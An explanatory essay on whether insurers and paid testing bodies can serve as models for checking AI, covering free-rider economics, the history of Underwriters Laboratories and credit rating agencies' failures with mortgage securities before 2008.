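# Insurers and testing laboratories as precedents for privately funded checking of AI

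## Why anyone pays to check a product that others rely on

Private checking is the examination of a product, a company or a financial security by a non-governmental body whose verdict other people rely on. The checker may be a laboratory that tests electrical goods, an agency that grades bonds, an auditor, or an insurer that inspects a factory before agreeing to cover it. Bonds and electrical goods have had such checkers for more than a century. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now hire outside evaluators, and insurers have begun to back vendors' promises about how well an AI product will perform.

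People who want better checking of AI often look to older industries for models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop where participants named two possible models, insurers and Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body founded in 1894 with money from fire insurers. But private checkers can also fail, as credit rating agencies did when they gave top grades to mortgage securities before the crash of 2007 and 2008. It is not obvious why anyone should pay for checking, and how well a checker works may depend on who does.

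### The free-rider problem in checking

A safety test is expensive to run, but sharing the result costs almost nothing. If a laboratory finds that a heater can catch fire, the finding protects every household that owns one, including those that paid nothing for the test. Each household therefore does best to wait for somebody else to pay.

Economists call this the free-rider problem. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a free rider as anyone who enjoys a benefit without paying any of the cost of producing it. The entry quotes David Hume's example of a meadow that needs draining. Two neighbours can agree to drain it because each can see that the project will fail if either drops out, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The economist Mancur Olson gave the argument its general form in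 *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He built on Paul Samuelson's account of public goods as goods that cost nothing extra when one more person uses them and that suppliers cannot withhold from people who do not pay.

A published safety finding comes close on both counts. How close depends partly on technology, because a supplier who can keep non-payers from using a good can charge for it. Rating agencies sold their ratings to investors for decades, then began charging the companies that issued the bonds in the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) lists several proposed reasons for the change, including the arrival of fast photocopiers, which raised fears that people would copy the ratings without paying.

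A checker, or whoever hired it, can keep the finding secret. Secrecy makes it easier to recover the cost of the test but wastes most of the test's value. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises the concern that when a firm treats what it has learned about an AI system's errors as a private advantage, other firms repeat those errors.

The manufacturer knows the heater better than anyone and could test it, but buyers cannot easily tell an honest in-house test from a self-serving one, and the manufacturer may not bear the full cost of a fire. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to organise outside evaluation of AI, cites an older result from the economics of safety regulation. The result is that firms engaged in risky activities know more about the dangers than outsiders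 do, but may still spend too little on understanding or reducing them.

### When one party has enough at stake

An invented example shows how a private party can pay anyway. Suppose 1,000 people own the same model of heater. A $50,000 test would reveal a wiring fault, which the maker would then correct in every unit. With this fix, each owner's expected loss (the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability) would fall by $200.

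The test is worth running, since it costs $50,000 and prevents $200,000 of expected losses across 1,000 owners. No owner will buy it alone, because that would mean spending $50,000 to save $200. If all 1,000 split the bill, each would pay $50 and come out $150 ahead. But an owner who refuses to contribute while the others pay for the test comes out $200 ahead, so each owner has a reason to refuse.

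Now suppose the owners have fire insurance, so the insurers pay for the fires. The savings then go to the insurers instead of being spread across 1,000 households.

| Who considers paying | Owners covered | Expected losses saved | Left after a $50,000 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One uninsured owner | 1 | $200 | −$49,800 |
| Insurer covering 10% of owners | 100 | $20,000 | −$30,000 |
| Insurer covering 25% | 250 | $50,000 | $0 |
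| Insurer covering 40% | 400 | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Association of ten insurers covering 10% each | 1,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |

The insurer that covers 40% of the heater owners pays for the test, even though the other 600 owners and their insurers get $120,000 of protection for free. Olson called a group "privileged" when at least one member gains more from a public good than it would cost to supply it alone. An insurer that covers more than a quarter of the owners is such a member.

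An insurer with a 10% share would save only $20,000 from a $50,000 test, so it won't pay for the test unless it can find partners. Ten such insurers face a free-rider problem, because each would like the other nine to pay. Still, ten companies in one trade can cooperate more like Hume's two neighbours than like his thousand. If they split the bill equally, each pays $5,000 to save $20,000. Even three of them could fund the test at a profit, for about $16,700 each. Car insurers share the cost of testing in this way, through an industry institute that crash-tests cars and rates them. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe the arrangement in an article for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, condensed from their paper *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012).

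The same article gives a smaller example with similar arithmetic to the heater case. A car owner who installs an anti-theft transmitter makes car theft riskier in general, which protects other people's cars. The owner cannot charge those people for the protection, so too few owners buy the device. An insurer covers many of the cars that benefit, so it has a reason to subsidise the purchase, and insurers often take 20% off the premium of a driver who installs one. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) makes the same argument about houses. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours. Its owner has little reason to care about that, but an insurer that covers most of the street benefits from the protection to every house it insures.

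### How fewer accidents become an insurer's profit

An insurer sells a promise to pay for certain losses, and the premium is the price of that promise. Underwriting is deciding whether to accept a risk, on what terms and at what price. The loss ratio is claims paid divided by premiums earned; some insurers also count the cost of handling claims. Suppose the insurer with 400 heater owners charges each $500 and expects to pay out $300 on each. It earns $200,000 and expects to pay $120,000, a loss ratio of 60%. After the test, expected claims fall to $40,000 and the loss ratio to 20%. The insurer expects to save $80,000, which is more than the $50,000 the test costs.

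That calculation assumes the premium stays the same. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out in the Cato Institute article that once a customer has paid, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing losses. At renewal, however, a rival can offer the same customers a lower price because they are now safer. Suppose the $200 saving on each heater is spread evenly over four years, and competition forces the insurer to pass on to customers everything it saves after the first year. The insurer then keeps $50 per owner, or $20,000 in all, and the test is no longer profitable.

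Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes this leakage seriously and reports that empirical studies are consistent with it, finding that monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses than competing ones. One of Trout's examples is American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover for American nuclear plants. It permanently employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and bases premiums partly on the results. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups competing to provide AI cover, and so has a professional interest in the idea that insurers can make AI safer. The point about competition, however, suggests that these start-ups would invest less in reducing losses than a monopoly insurer would.

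Insurers also examine their customers because of moral hazard and adverse selection, which have little to do with public goods. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. For example, an owner with full cover may leave the heater on overnight. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to buy cover whose price does not reflect their risk. If every homeowner is charged $500, the policy is a bargain for people with old wiring and poor value for everyone else, so the insurer can end up covering mostly houses with old wiring. To reduce these problems, the insurer can inspect houses before it sells a policy, charge more for the dangerous ones, and make every customer bear the first part of any loss.

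These precautions protect the insurer's finances, but they don't necessarily make the world safer than it would be without insurance, because some of them only undo carelessness that the insurance itself caused (moral hazard). Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" only when the insurer's efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard adds. Nobody in the debate disputes that this sometimes happens, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions.

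### Three ways to fund a checker

A checker can get private funding from the party that bears the losses, the party it checks, or the people who use its findings. Each payer wants something different in return.

The loss-bearer, usually an insurer, pays when the examined product fails, so it has good reason to want an accurate verdict. If the checker is too lenient, the insurer pays claims it did not expect, and if the checker is too strict, the insurer turns away customers who would have been profitable. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, recommends looking closely at having insurers pay for the checking. But an insurer's interest in accuracy extends only to losses it has agreed to cover. A liability insurer also saves money whether a customer avoids doing harm or only escapes blame for it. Trout concedes that lawyers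 are sometimes a safer investment for such an insurer than safety is.

When the examined party pays for the check, it wants a favourable verdict that other people will believe. In the bond market, under the "issuer pays" model, the seller of a bond pays for its rating, and a better grade lets the seller borrow more cheaply. The need to be believed limits flattery to some extent, because a grade that everyone knows is for sale is worthless even to the party that bought it. How much it limits flattery is disputed. AI evaluation currently relies on this arrangement. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the organisations that assess AI are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from the AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues add that the companies also choose their evaluators, which gives an evaluator who hopes for repeat business a reason to be lenient.

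Users of a verdict, such as investors who subscribe to a ratings service, want it to be accurate but would prefer that someone else pay for it. Investors often bear losses too, since a bad bond costs its holder money. But a small investor, like a single heater owner, has too little at stake to pay for much checking. Users also do not always want an accurate verdict. If a rule forbids a fund to hold low-grade bonds, its managers may happily pay for a generous grade that lets them buy the bonds they already wanted.

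*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) models the last two arrangements mathematically. Firms sell claims on an uncertain future output. Some firms are riskier than others, but investors cannot tell which, and anyone can pay a fixed cost to find out about a given firm. When investors pay, the outcome is efficient if they can overcome free riding; otherwise, the market produces too little information. When the issuer pays, the outcome is efficient if the issuer must publish whatever it learns. If the issuer can choose what to reveal, the market spends too much on information, and the information is still distorted. Cooley once sat on the board of managers of the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which is relevant to the paper's finding that issuer payment can work.

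Real arrangements mix these forms. When an insurer backs a vendor's guarantee of an AI product, the insurer bears the loss, but the vendor it examines is also the customer paying the premium. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists other possible ways to pay for checking AI, including payments by business customers in high-stakes industries, a levy on the whole AI industry, and a common fund run by a regulator. It adds that there is little empirical evidence on how well the alternatives work.

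### Three views of private checking

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers with losses at stake check well, in some fields better than government does. Others think that paid checkers serve whoever pays them. Their standard example is the rating agencies before 2008, and Kalkar and colleagues apply this view to AI evaluators.

The remaining view is that an insurer faced with an unfamiliar danger mostly raises the premium or writes an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from cover, and seldom does much to reduce the danger. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout quotes as the leading pessimists about AI, expect liability insurers to price AI cover in ways that give firms little reason to reduce the risk.

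## The case for insurers as checkers: fire insurance and Underwriters Laboratories

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, a textile manufacturer in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had built his mill to resist fire. The insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners started a mutual company, an insurer owned by its customers. It inspected members' mills and kept premiums low by preventing fires. Mill owners elsewhere in New England formed similar companies, which became known as the factory mutuals. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, took the same approach to steam boilers, whose explosions killed many people, by inspecting the boilers it insured.

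These companies checked their own customers' property, while Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed from 1894, checked products that anyone might buy. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to pay for safety standards for AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human supervision), and they call Underwriters Laboratories the most consequential precedent for this.

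### Why insurers might check better than governments

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue argue for insurers by comparing them with regulators and courts. Government agencies often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and they don't pay their staff according to results. A court learns only what the two sides present. An insurer collects information from every application and claim, and pools it with other insurers through shared bureaus. In their Cato Institute article, they point out that an agency can misjudge a danger without paying for the harm, whereas an insurer that keeps misjudging dangers will go out of business.

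An insurer sees many cases, so it knows things its customers don't. For example, an insurer with claims from a thousand mills knows how much difference sprinklers make and can tell a mill owner whether they are worth buying.

Competition weakens an insurer's incentive to pay for research, but it can strengthen the incentive to require known precautions. Suppose a $50 part would cut the expected loss on each heater by $200. An insurer can require the part and take $120 off the premium, which leaves the customer $70 better off and the insurer $80 better off. A rival that ignores the part cannot match the price without losing money. Or the insurer can make the part optional and offer the discount only to people who install it. Owners who can install it cheaply will do so and the rest will pay the higher premium, whereas a government rule usually requires the same precaution from everyone.

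An insurer can also refuse to cover a customer, which can keep that person out of an activity much as a licensing authority can. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue, 2015) gives several examples. Most Americans cannot buy a house without a mortgage, and cannot get a mortgage without home insurance. Most states forbid people to drive without liability cover, and it is hard to practise law or medicine without it.

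Some of the best evidence in *Outsourcing Regulation* concerns fuel storage tanks. A change in the law made tank owners switch from government clean-up funds to private insurers, who charged more for riskier tanks. Accidents fell by more than 20%. The study that Ben-Shahar and Logue cite estimated that the switch prevented 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs. The study compares two kinds of cover, so it is evidence that pricing by risk works better than a public fund without such pricing. It does not show whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. Ben-Shahar and Logue also accept that an insurer's interests sometimes differ from society's, and that the profit motive "is not a panacea".

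Trout and colleagues apply the argument to AI. Most customers for AI cover will be businesses that build or use products based on AI models, and they will resist irrelevant or overly burdensome rules. But a liability insurer pays when a customer's product harms somebody else, so it cannot let the rules become too weak. They conclude that insurers have good reason to find a sensible balance. Trout and two of the colleagues work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes a certifiable standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The report discloses this conflict of interest.

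AI insurers have seen few cases, however, and those may not help much. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so records of past losses quickly go out of date. They want insurers to rely on tests instead. Trout argues elsewhere that testing is easier for AI than it was for nuclear power, because engineers can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails. Fire insurers had a similar problem in the 1890s, because they had centuries of experience with fire but very little with electricity.

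### Electricity at the Chicago fair

William Henry Merrill studied electrical engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then became an electrical inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers. Inventors were producing electrical devices so quickly that inspectors struggled to keep up, and Merrill urged the board to start testing equipment before it went on sale. The board turned him down. Insurers in every other city could have used a Boston laboratory's findings for free.

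The World's Columbian Exposition opened in Chicago in May 1893, with miles of electrical wiring in buildings faced with jute and plaster. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the fair's insurers were so worried that they considered refusing to cover it. Daniel Burnham, who directed construction, responded by strengthening the fair's fire department and water supply and adopting stricter inspections than he had planned.

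Two regional insurers' associations brought Merrill from Boston to examine the wiring and fire alarms. The insurers then issued their policies, at least partly because of what Merrill found. *Our History*, published by UL Research Institutes, one of the laboratory's successor organisations, reports that the fair had no major electrical fire, though smaller ones broke out.

The episode fits Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument well. The insurers wanted the premiums but feared the claims. Although no law required it, the builders reduced the danger because the insurers might otherwise have refused cover.

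### The first tests

During the fair Merrill met many makers of electrical equipment, who later asked how they could confirm that their products were safe. With support from the insurers' associations and some of the makers, Merrill opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau on the third floor of a Chicago fire patrol station. According to Brearley's *A Symbol of Safety* (1923), the bureau had about $350 worth of equipment and a staff of Merrill, one helper and a clerk.

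Merrill signed the first official report on 24 March 1894. It dealt with an asbestos paper sold as "Noncombustible Insulation", which its maker claimed was fireproof and non-absorbent. Merrill found that the paper was fireproof but absorbent, and that it could not count as an insulating material.

The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, soon began to contribute money. In 1895 the team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. The National Board had a much better reason to pay than the Boston board did, because few insurers were outside it to benefit for free. Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, report that its members already collected over 90% of the country's insurance premiums by 1875.

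Its members also had heavy losses to reduce. According to Crawford and Goh, American fire insurers paid out nearly $80 million more from 1860 to 1907 than they earned from underwriting. The San Francisco earthquake and fires of 1906 wiped out all the underwriting profit they had made since 1860.

The laboratory soon took on other hazards. In the 1890s people began to light buildings with acetylene gas, and the crude generators that produced it sometimes exploded. Insurers' engineers studied the generators in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta, but their reports conflicted, so the National Board moved all the testing to Chicago. Brearley gives such disagreements between experts as one reason the laboratory grew, since insurers needed a tester whose verdict they would all accept.

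In November 1901 Merrill incorporated the bureau as Underwriters' Laboratories. Its Illinois charter allowed it to test appliances and make contracts with manufacturers about recommending their products to insurers. In 1903 the National Board gave it money to expand, which helped pay for a fireproof building in Chicago.

That December a fire at the city's Iroquois Theatre killed more than 600 people. The theatre had opened five weeks earlier and advertised itself as "absolutely fireproof". UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* reports that the theatre's fireman used the extinguishers on the flames with no effect. Merrill later said that each $3 extinguisher was a five-cent tube containing ten cents' worth of baking soda. A theatre owner could not easily tell by looking at the tube that it was useless.

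In 1906 the laboratory began labelling products that met its standards. UL Research Institutes describe the label as partly a response to the Iroquois fire. Brearley says it grew out of manufacturers' need for continued recognition of products that had passed. Both could be true, since an honest maker of extinguishers would also want customers to recognise fakes.

### How a product earned the label

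A manufacturer applied for a test and filed a description of the product. The laboratory then said how many samples it needed and in what sizes. It usually needed only one sample of a large device, but often many of a small one. Inspectors travelled to the largest machines, such as industrial boilers, at the manufacturer's expense.

The engineers then put the product through harsher conditions than it was likely to meet in use, to find out where it would fail. They exploded some products and corroded others. In one test they heated a safe until it was red-hot and dropped it from the height of a third storey onto a pile of bricks. In 1916 the average investigation took a month, though some lasted six.

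A 1911 manual set out what each report should contain, including the maker's claims for the device, how the engineers had tested it, and how it had performed in service. The manual also gave the engineers standard terms. Many products came back for further tests, so it helped if different engineers could compare their results.

A council of outside experts had to approve each of the engineers' reports before the laboratory released it. *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012) reprints a 1914 address in which Merrill described this system to the National Fire Protection Association. At the time, the council had 22 members, including the director of the federal Bureau of Standards. Merrill believed that people with long experience of how products behaved in the field could best judge what a laboratory result meant. Many of the experts were prominent insurance underwriters, and Underwriters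 Laboratories maintains that none had a personal or business conflict of interest.

About half of the products passed, and manufacturers paid for the test either way. The laboratory sent favourable results to its branches and to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins. If a product failed, the manufacturer could consult the published standard, change the design and pay for another test. The laboratory refused to advise manufacturers on failed products, which would have meant judging its own advice at the next test.

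Merrill told the 1914 meeting that a test on one sample, however thorough, could not show whether the factory would keep making the product to the same quality. Inspectors therefore visited about 1,000 factories, daily where necessary. They tested the output and attached labels only to goods that matched the approved sample. In some industries they also collected labelled products after long use and tested them again. By 1914, 60% of the laboratory's work took place outside its own buildings. Manufacturers used about 40 million labels in 1913, up from a few thousand in the first year.

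Merrill also saw the label as a way to protect good manufacturers. Without it, a company that made its hose or wire more cheaply could undercut its rivals, who would have to lower their quality to survive. Regular inspection limited that kind of competition.

The same problem is worse for AI, because a developer can change a product every week without retooling a factory. Trout and colleagues admit that this makes the comparison with electrical goods imperfect, and say that standards for AI agents will need much more frequent revision. AIUC-1 requires new performance tests every quarter, whereas Merrill's inspectors could visit a factory every day.

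The laboratory's early work on automatic sprinklers shows how an unfavourable report could improve a product. Merrill and William Robinson, an engineer who had inspected sprinklers for Chicago's insurers, criticised some of the standard models. They feared that more established experts in the East would attack their findings, so they sat up at night checking the reports page by page. Merrill recalled that after they sent the reports out, the manufacturers came to see them and began making the suggested improvements.

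Merrill had no legal power over these companies. But insurers read the reports, and a factory owner who bought sprinklers would want a model that insurers respected. The story comes from Merrill himself, who had good reason to remember it favorably, and he does not identify the manufacturers or what they changed.

### Grading towns

Homeowners cannot buy some kinds of fire protection themselves, such as water mains and fire brigades. After a fire in Baltimore in 1904 caused over $50 million in losses, including $30 million for insurers, the National Board began to inspect whole cities. Crawford and Goh report that its engineers examined 55 large cities at a cost to the members of $183,635. They looked at dangers in crowded districts and made detailed recommendations to each city. St Louis acted on 55% of its recommendations within a year. Within eighteen months of the committee's first report,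 43 of the cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defences, or about $27 for every dollar the insurers spent on the inspections.

Some of that spending would surely have happened anyway. The committee delivered its report in May 1906, a month after San Francisco burned. City governments already knew that fire was dangerous, so they probably learned more from the inspections about what to buy.

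In 1915 the National Board turned its approach into a grading schedule, a descendant of which is still in use. As Trout and colleagues explain, the Insurance Services Office, which supplies data and ratings to American insurers, scores each community from 0 to 105.5 on its water supply, emergency communications, and fire department equipment and training. Insurers use the scores to set premiums, so property owners in a town with a better fire service pay less. A separate schedule uses more than 1,200 pieces of data to grade how well a community adopts and enforces up-to-date building codes.

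*Outsourcing Regulation* gives a political reason why such grades might work. Voters seldom care about building codes except after a disaster, while the construction industry cares about them all the time and generally wants them lenient. A published grade lets residents compare their town with its neighbours, and a higher premium gives them a reason to complain.

Trout and colleagues want a similar score for AI agents, covering their safeguards, monitoring and results under stress tests. They say the grading schedules work, and cite an estimate by the National Institute of Building Sciences that adopting updated building codes brings $11 of benefit for every $1 of cost. The estimate is good evidence for building codes but weaker evidence for grading, because we would also need to know how many towns adopted better codes because of their grades.

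### How much safer did insurers make people?

Much of the early record comes from the laboratory itself. Its chief executive wrote the foreword to *Engineering Progress*, and the laboratory owned the copyright to Brearley's book, whose subtitle calls the laboratory an institution "organized for service—not profit". Both books still have some value, and *Engineering Progress* includes some unflattering facts. It quotes a letter in which Merrill told the National Board that the insurance business had contributed a quarter of a million dollars to the laboratory. Merrill objected to press notices about the National Board's large annual contributions and said that the published accounts would contradict them.

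By 1916 the laboratory's budget was $300,000 a year, more than the whole sum Merrill mentioned. Insurers started the laboratory and helped house it, but manufacturers' fees must have paid for much of its growth.

Insurers also had a motive to defend their prices. In the late nineteenth century, state officials grew suspicious of insurers who set prices together. Crawford and Goh observe that when critics attacked high premiums, the industry's research bodies produced risk assessments that justified those premiums and headed off further scrutiny. An industry that uses its research to defend its prices has less reason to publicise evidence that risks are falling, though this does not make its tests wrong.

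Independent historians are less celebratory. In *The Disaster Experts* (2011), Knowles follows the insurance inspectors, engineers and other professionals who became authorities on disaster over the past century, and asks why they are only slightly closer to protecting the public than they were a decade earlier. He also complains that a country with elaborate fire codes still let developers experiment with buildings as risky as the Twin Towers. Knowles does see Merrill's expert councils as a significant step in American risk prevention, according to Underwriters Laboratories, whose own history relies on the book in several places.

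Fire statistics do not show clearly whether the laboratory's testing reduced the risk of fire. America's fire losses were about $520 million in 1906, the year of the San Francisco fire, and nearly $500 million in 1921, after 27 years of testing. Prices roughly doubled between those years and the country gained many more buildings, so the risk to a typical building may well have fallen. But in 1922 Alvah Small, a vice-president of the laboratory, called the losses "staggering, incessant and expanding", which shows that even people inside the laboratory did not think they had solved the problem. Builders often ignored the codes, and no laboratory could stop people from being careless or setting fires on purpose.

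More recent figures look better, but the improvement is hard to credit to insurers. Crawford and Goh report that fires struck just over 350,000 American homes in 2023, less than half the number in 1980, and attribute much of the improvement to the early work of the National Board and the laboratory. But over the same decades, most homes also got smoke alarms, and far fewer people smoked in bed.

Trout and colleagues give a more specific example, a device that cuts off the power when it detects dangerous electrical arcing. The laboratory introduced a standard for the device in 1996, and the national electrical code began to require it in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. However, insurers had stopped funding the laboratory in 1917, when it began to rely on manufacturers' fees. The device may be a success for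 private standards, but it is not evidence that a checker needs insurers' money.

The early pass rate is better evidence that the laboratory took its work seriously, since a checker that wanted only to please manufacturers would not have failed half of their products. It doesn't show whether the testing prevented many fires. To find that out, one would want to compare similar towns or factories with and without approved equipment. The laboratory's histories don't make such a comparison, though the fuel-tank study made one of roughly this kind.

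The evidence from home insurance today is also mixed. American insurers fund an institute that designs standards for houses in storm-prone areas. According to Crawford and Goh, a study of Alabama homes after Hurricane Sally found that houses built to one of these standards had at least 55% fewer claims. Savings like these should lead insurers to offer discounts, yet Alabama law requires them to do so for coastal homes, which suggests that legislators did not trust insurers to share the savings voluntarily.

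Insurers can also refuse cover simply because they want to leave a market. The Californian town of Paradise lost over 90% of its buildings to a wildfire in 2018 and later wrote the institute's wildfire standards into local law. In January 2025 Mercury became the first major insurer to write new home policies there since the fire. It had issued only fifty when Crawford and Goh wrote, although the town had rebuilt about 2,600 homes. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) argues that people who praise insurers as private climate regulators overlook a quieter, simultaneous restructuring of the home insurance market.

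### Asbestos

Asbestos, the material in Merrill's first report, later became the laboratory's most serious embarrassment. Fire-prevention experts valued it because it does not burn. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work, along with that of the National Board and others, helped make asbestos popular in American houses and schools. People who inhaled its fibres while mining, manufacturing or removing it could develop fatal diseases, often decades later. In its history, the organisation also says that asbestos saved many lives by resisting fire. That is probably true, but the history includes no figure to compare with the deaths.

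Merrill correctly determined whether the asbestos paper would burn, absorb liquid or conduct electricity. Fire insurers would have lost money if he had been wrong about burning, but they would not have paid for a builder's lung disease, so they had no financial reason to ask about it. A more accurate fire test would only have made asbestos look better, without revealing the risk to builders' lungs.

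An AI insurer could have the same blind spot. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses from failures in the underlying models made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. This is sensible advice for an insurer that wants to stay solvent, but an insurer that followed it would have little financial reason to look for those faults.

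## The case against paid checkers: credit rating agencies before 2008

Underwriters Laboratories could fail about half of the products it tested without losing fees, because manufacturers paid either way. Credit rating agencies also took fees from the companies whose products they examined, but on riskier terms. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) quotes a 2008 statement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. According to the statement, an agency typically collected its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes received a "breakup fee" for work on a rating that never appeared.

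Critics of paid checkers argue that incentives like these lead a checker to decide borderline cases in its clients' favour. The need to be believed should restrain it, but may not if the fees are large and mistakes take years to come to light. The checker can then earn more by being lenient than it loses when people find out, and the staff who brought in the fees may have left by then.

Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the credit rating business. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), the report of a US Senate investigation, cites accounts that they issue about 98% of all credit ratings. Before the crash, they gave thousands of mortgage securities their top grade, AAA, which investors took to mean that a security was about as safe as US government debt. In 2007 and 2008, they downgraded thousands of these securities.

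### From investors' fees to issuers' fees

In 1909 John Moody published a book of letter grades for railroad bonds and sold it to investors. Several competitors, including the firms that later merged to form S&P, soon did the same. Investors bought these books to find out which borrowers would repay, so a publisher who graded the railroads too generously would have had trouble selling the next edition.

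In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. The agencies may have wanted someone else to pay because they feared that investors would photocopy ratings instead of buying them, but that does not explain why issuers agreed. Issuers may have agreed because the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 frightened investors and gave other borrowers a reason to pay for reassurance. Issuers also needed ratings to sell bonds to banks, which regulators discouraged from holding low-rated bonds. Or the agencies may have noticed that a rating helps both sides of a bond sale, so they could charge whichever side was easier to bill.

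These explanations could all be true, but they suggest different things about what issuers were buying. An issuer needs an agency that investors believe if it wants to calm nervous investors, but it can use the most generous agency allowed if it only needs to satisfy a rule.

The new arrangement seems to have worked tolerably well for ordinary corporate bonds. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) studied Moody's ratings from 1983 to 2008. In the recession at the start of the 2000s, Moody's downgraded more than 30% of corporate bonds, but by an average of only 1.8 notches (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AAA to the grade just below it). Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that the corporate ratings matched the bonds' risks well. Corporate issuers paid for their ratings too, so issuer payment alone cannot explain what went wrong with the ratings of mortgage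 securities.

### How home loans became AAA bonds

A mortgage-backed security is a kind of structured security, which is a bond backed by a pool of loans and divided into layers that absorb losses in a fixed order. An investment bank, called the arranger, bought thousands of home loans, pooled them, and sold bonds to investors, who received the borrowers' monthly payments.

Suppose the arranger divides a $1 billion pool of loans into a bottom layer of $50 million, a middle layer of $150 million and a top layer of $800 million. The bottom layer bears the first losses, and the top layer loses nothing until the other two are gone.

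| Loss on the whole pool | Bottom layer loses | Middle layer loses | Top layer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% ($30 million) | $30 million | $0 | $0 |
| 10% ($100 million) | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| 20% ($200 million) | $50 million | $150 million | $0 |
| 25% ($250 million) | $50 million | $150 million | $50 million |

The top layer can therefore be much safer than the loans behind it. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that arrangers typically got AAA ratings for 70% to 85% of a deal. The principle is sound, but the rating agencies had to forecast how much the pool might lose and decide how thick the lower layers needed to be.

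The arranger wanted the top layer to be as large as possible, because investors accept less interest on safer bonds. Efing and Hau estimate that a BBB layer, several grades below AAA, paid about 0.78 percentage points more interest a year than a comparable AAA layer. If an agency let the arranger of a $1 billion deal move $50 million from BBB to AAA, the deal would save about $390,000 in interest every year. The Senate investigators found that agencies charged at most $135,000 to rate a mortgage-backed security, so an arranger had much more to gain from a generous rating than from a lower fee.

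The middle layers were harder to sell, so arrangers bought them from many different deals, pooled them, and cut the new pool into layers, creating a kind of collateralised debt obligation (CDO). Most of a CDO could again earn a AAA grade, even if everything in it had been rated BBB. This made sense if only a few of the original pools would do badly. But if every pool in the example lost 20%, the original top layers would lose no money, while all the middle layers would be worthless. Every layer of a CDO made from those middle layers would be worthless too, including the AAA one.

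In practice, the pools held similar kinds of assets. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs built from other securities between 2005 and 2007. On average, about 70% of their assets were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs that also depended on housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006.

### Shopping for a rating

An arranger could find out what rating a deal would get before committing to it. It sent one or more agencies data on the loans and a plan for the layers. An analyst ran the data through the agency's model and told the arranger whether the lower layers were thick enough to protect the top one. If they weren't, the arranger could replace some of the riskier loans, thicken the lower layers or try another agency. An arranger could redesign a deal in days, whereas a company that wants a better rating for its bonds may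 have to pay off debts or sell a factory.

Some arrangers designed deals around a particular rating model. An early Moody's model for CDOs gave more diverse pools better scores, so the managers who chose the assets bought securities from a range of industries. Early CDOs held securities backed by aircraft and mutual fund fees, among other things.

Rating shopping means asking several agencies for a provisional rating and paying only for the most favourable. It can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose the right size for a deal's AAA layer is 78%, and three honest agencies estimate 76%, 78% and 80%. Their average is correct, but the arranger hires the agency that said 80%, and investors never see the other two estimates. The more complicated the security, the more the honest estimates will differ, and the more the arranger gains by choosing among them. Benmelech and Dlugosz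 cite Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, who make this point with a mathematical model.

Agencies that keep losing business may also relax their standards to win work, which is usually called catering. Catering is more worrying than shopping because it also affects deals with several ratings. An investor can guard against shopping by insisting on two ratings, but that does not help much if both agencies have relaxed their assumptions.

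The threat to go elsewhere was serious because a few banks controlled most of the business. CFO magazine reported figures from the SEC's 2008 examination of the three big agencies. Twelve arrangers accounted for 80% of a sample of 642 deals backed by subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit), and 11 accounted for 92% of a sample of 368 CDOs built from mortgage securities. The 12 largest CDO arrangers were also among the 13 largest arrangers of mortgage-backed securities, so an agency that upset one of them could lose both kinds of work.

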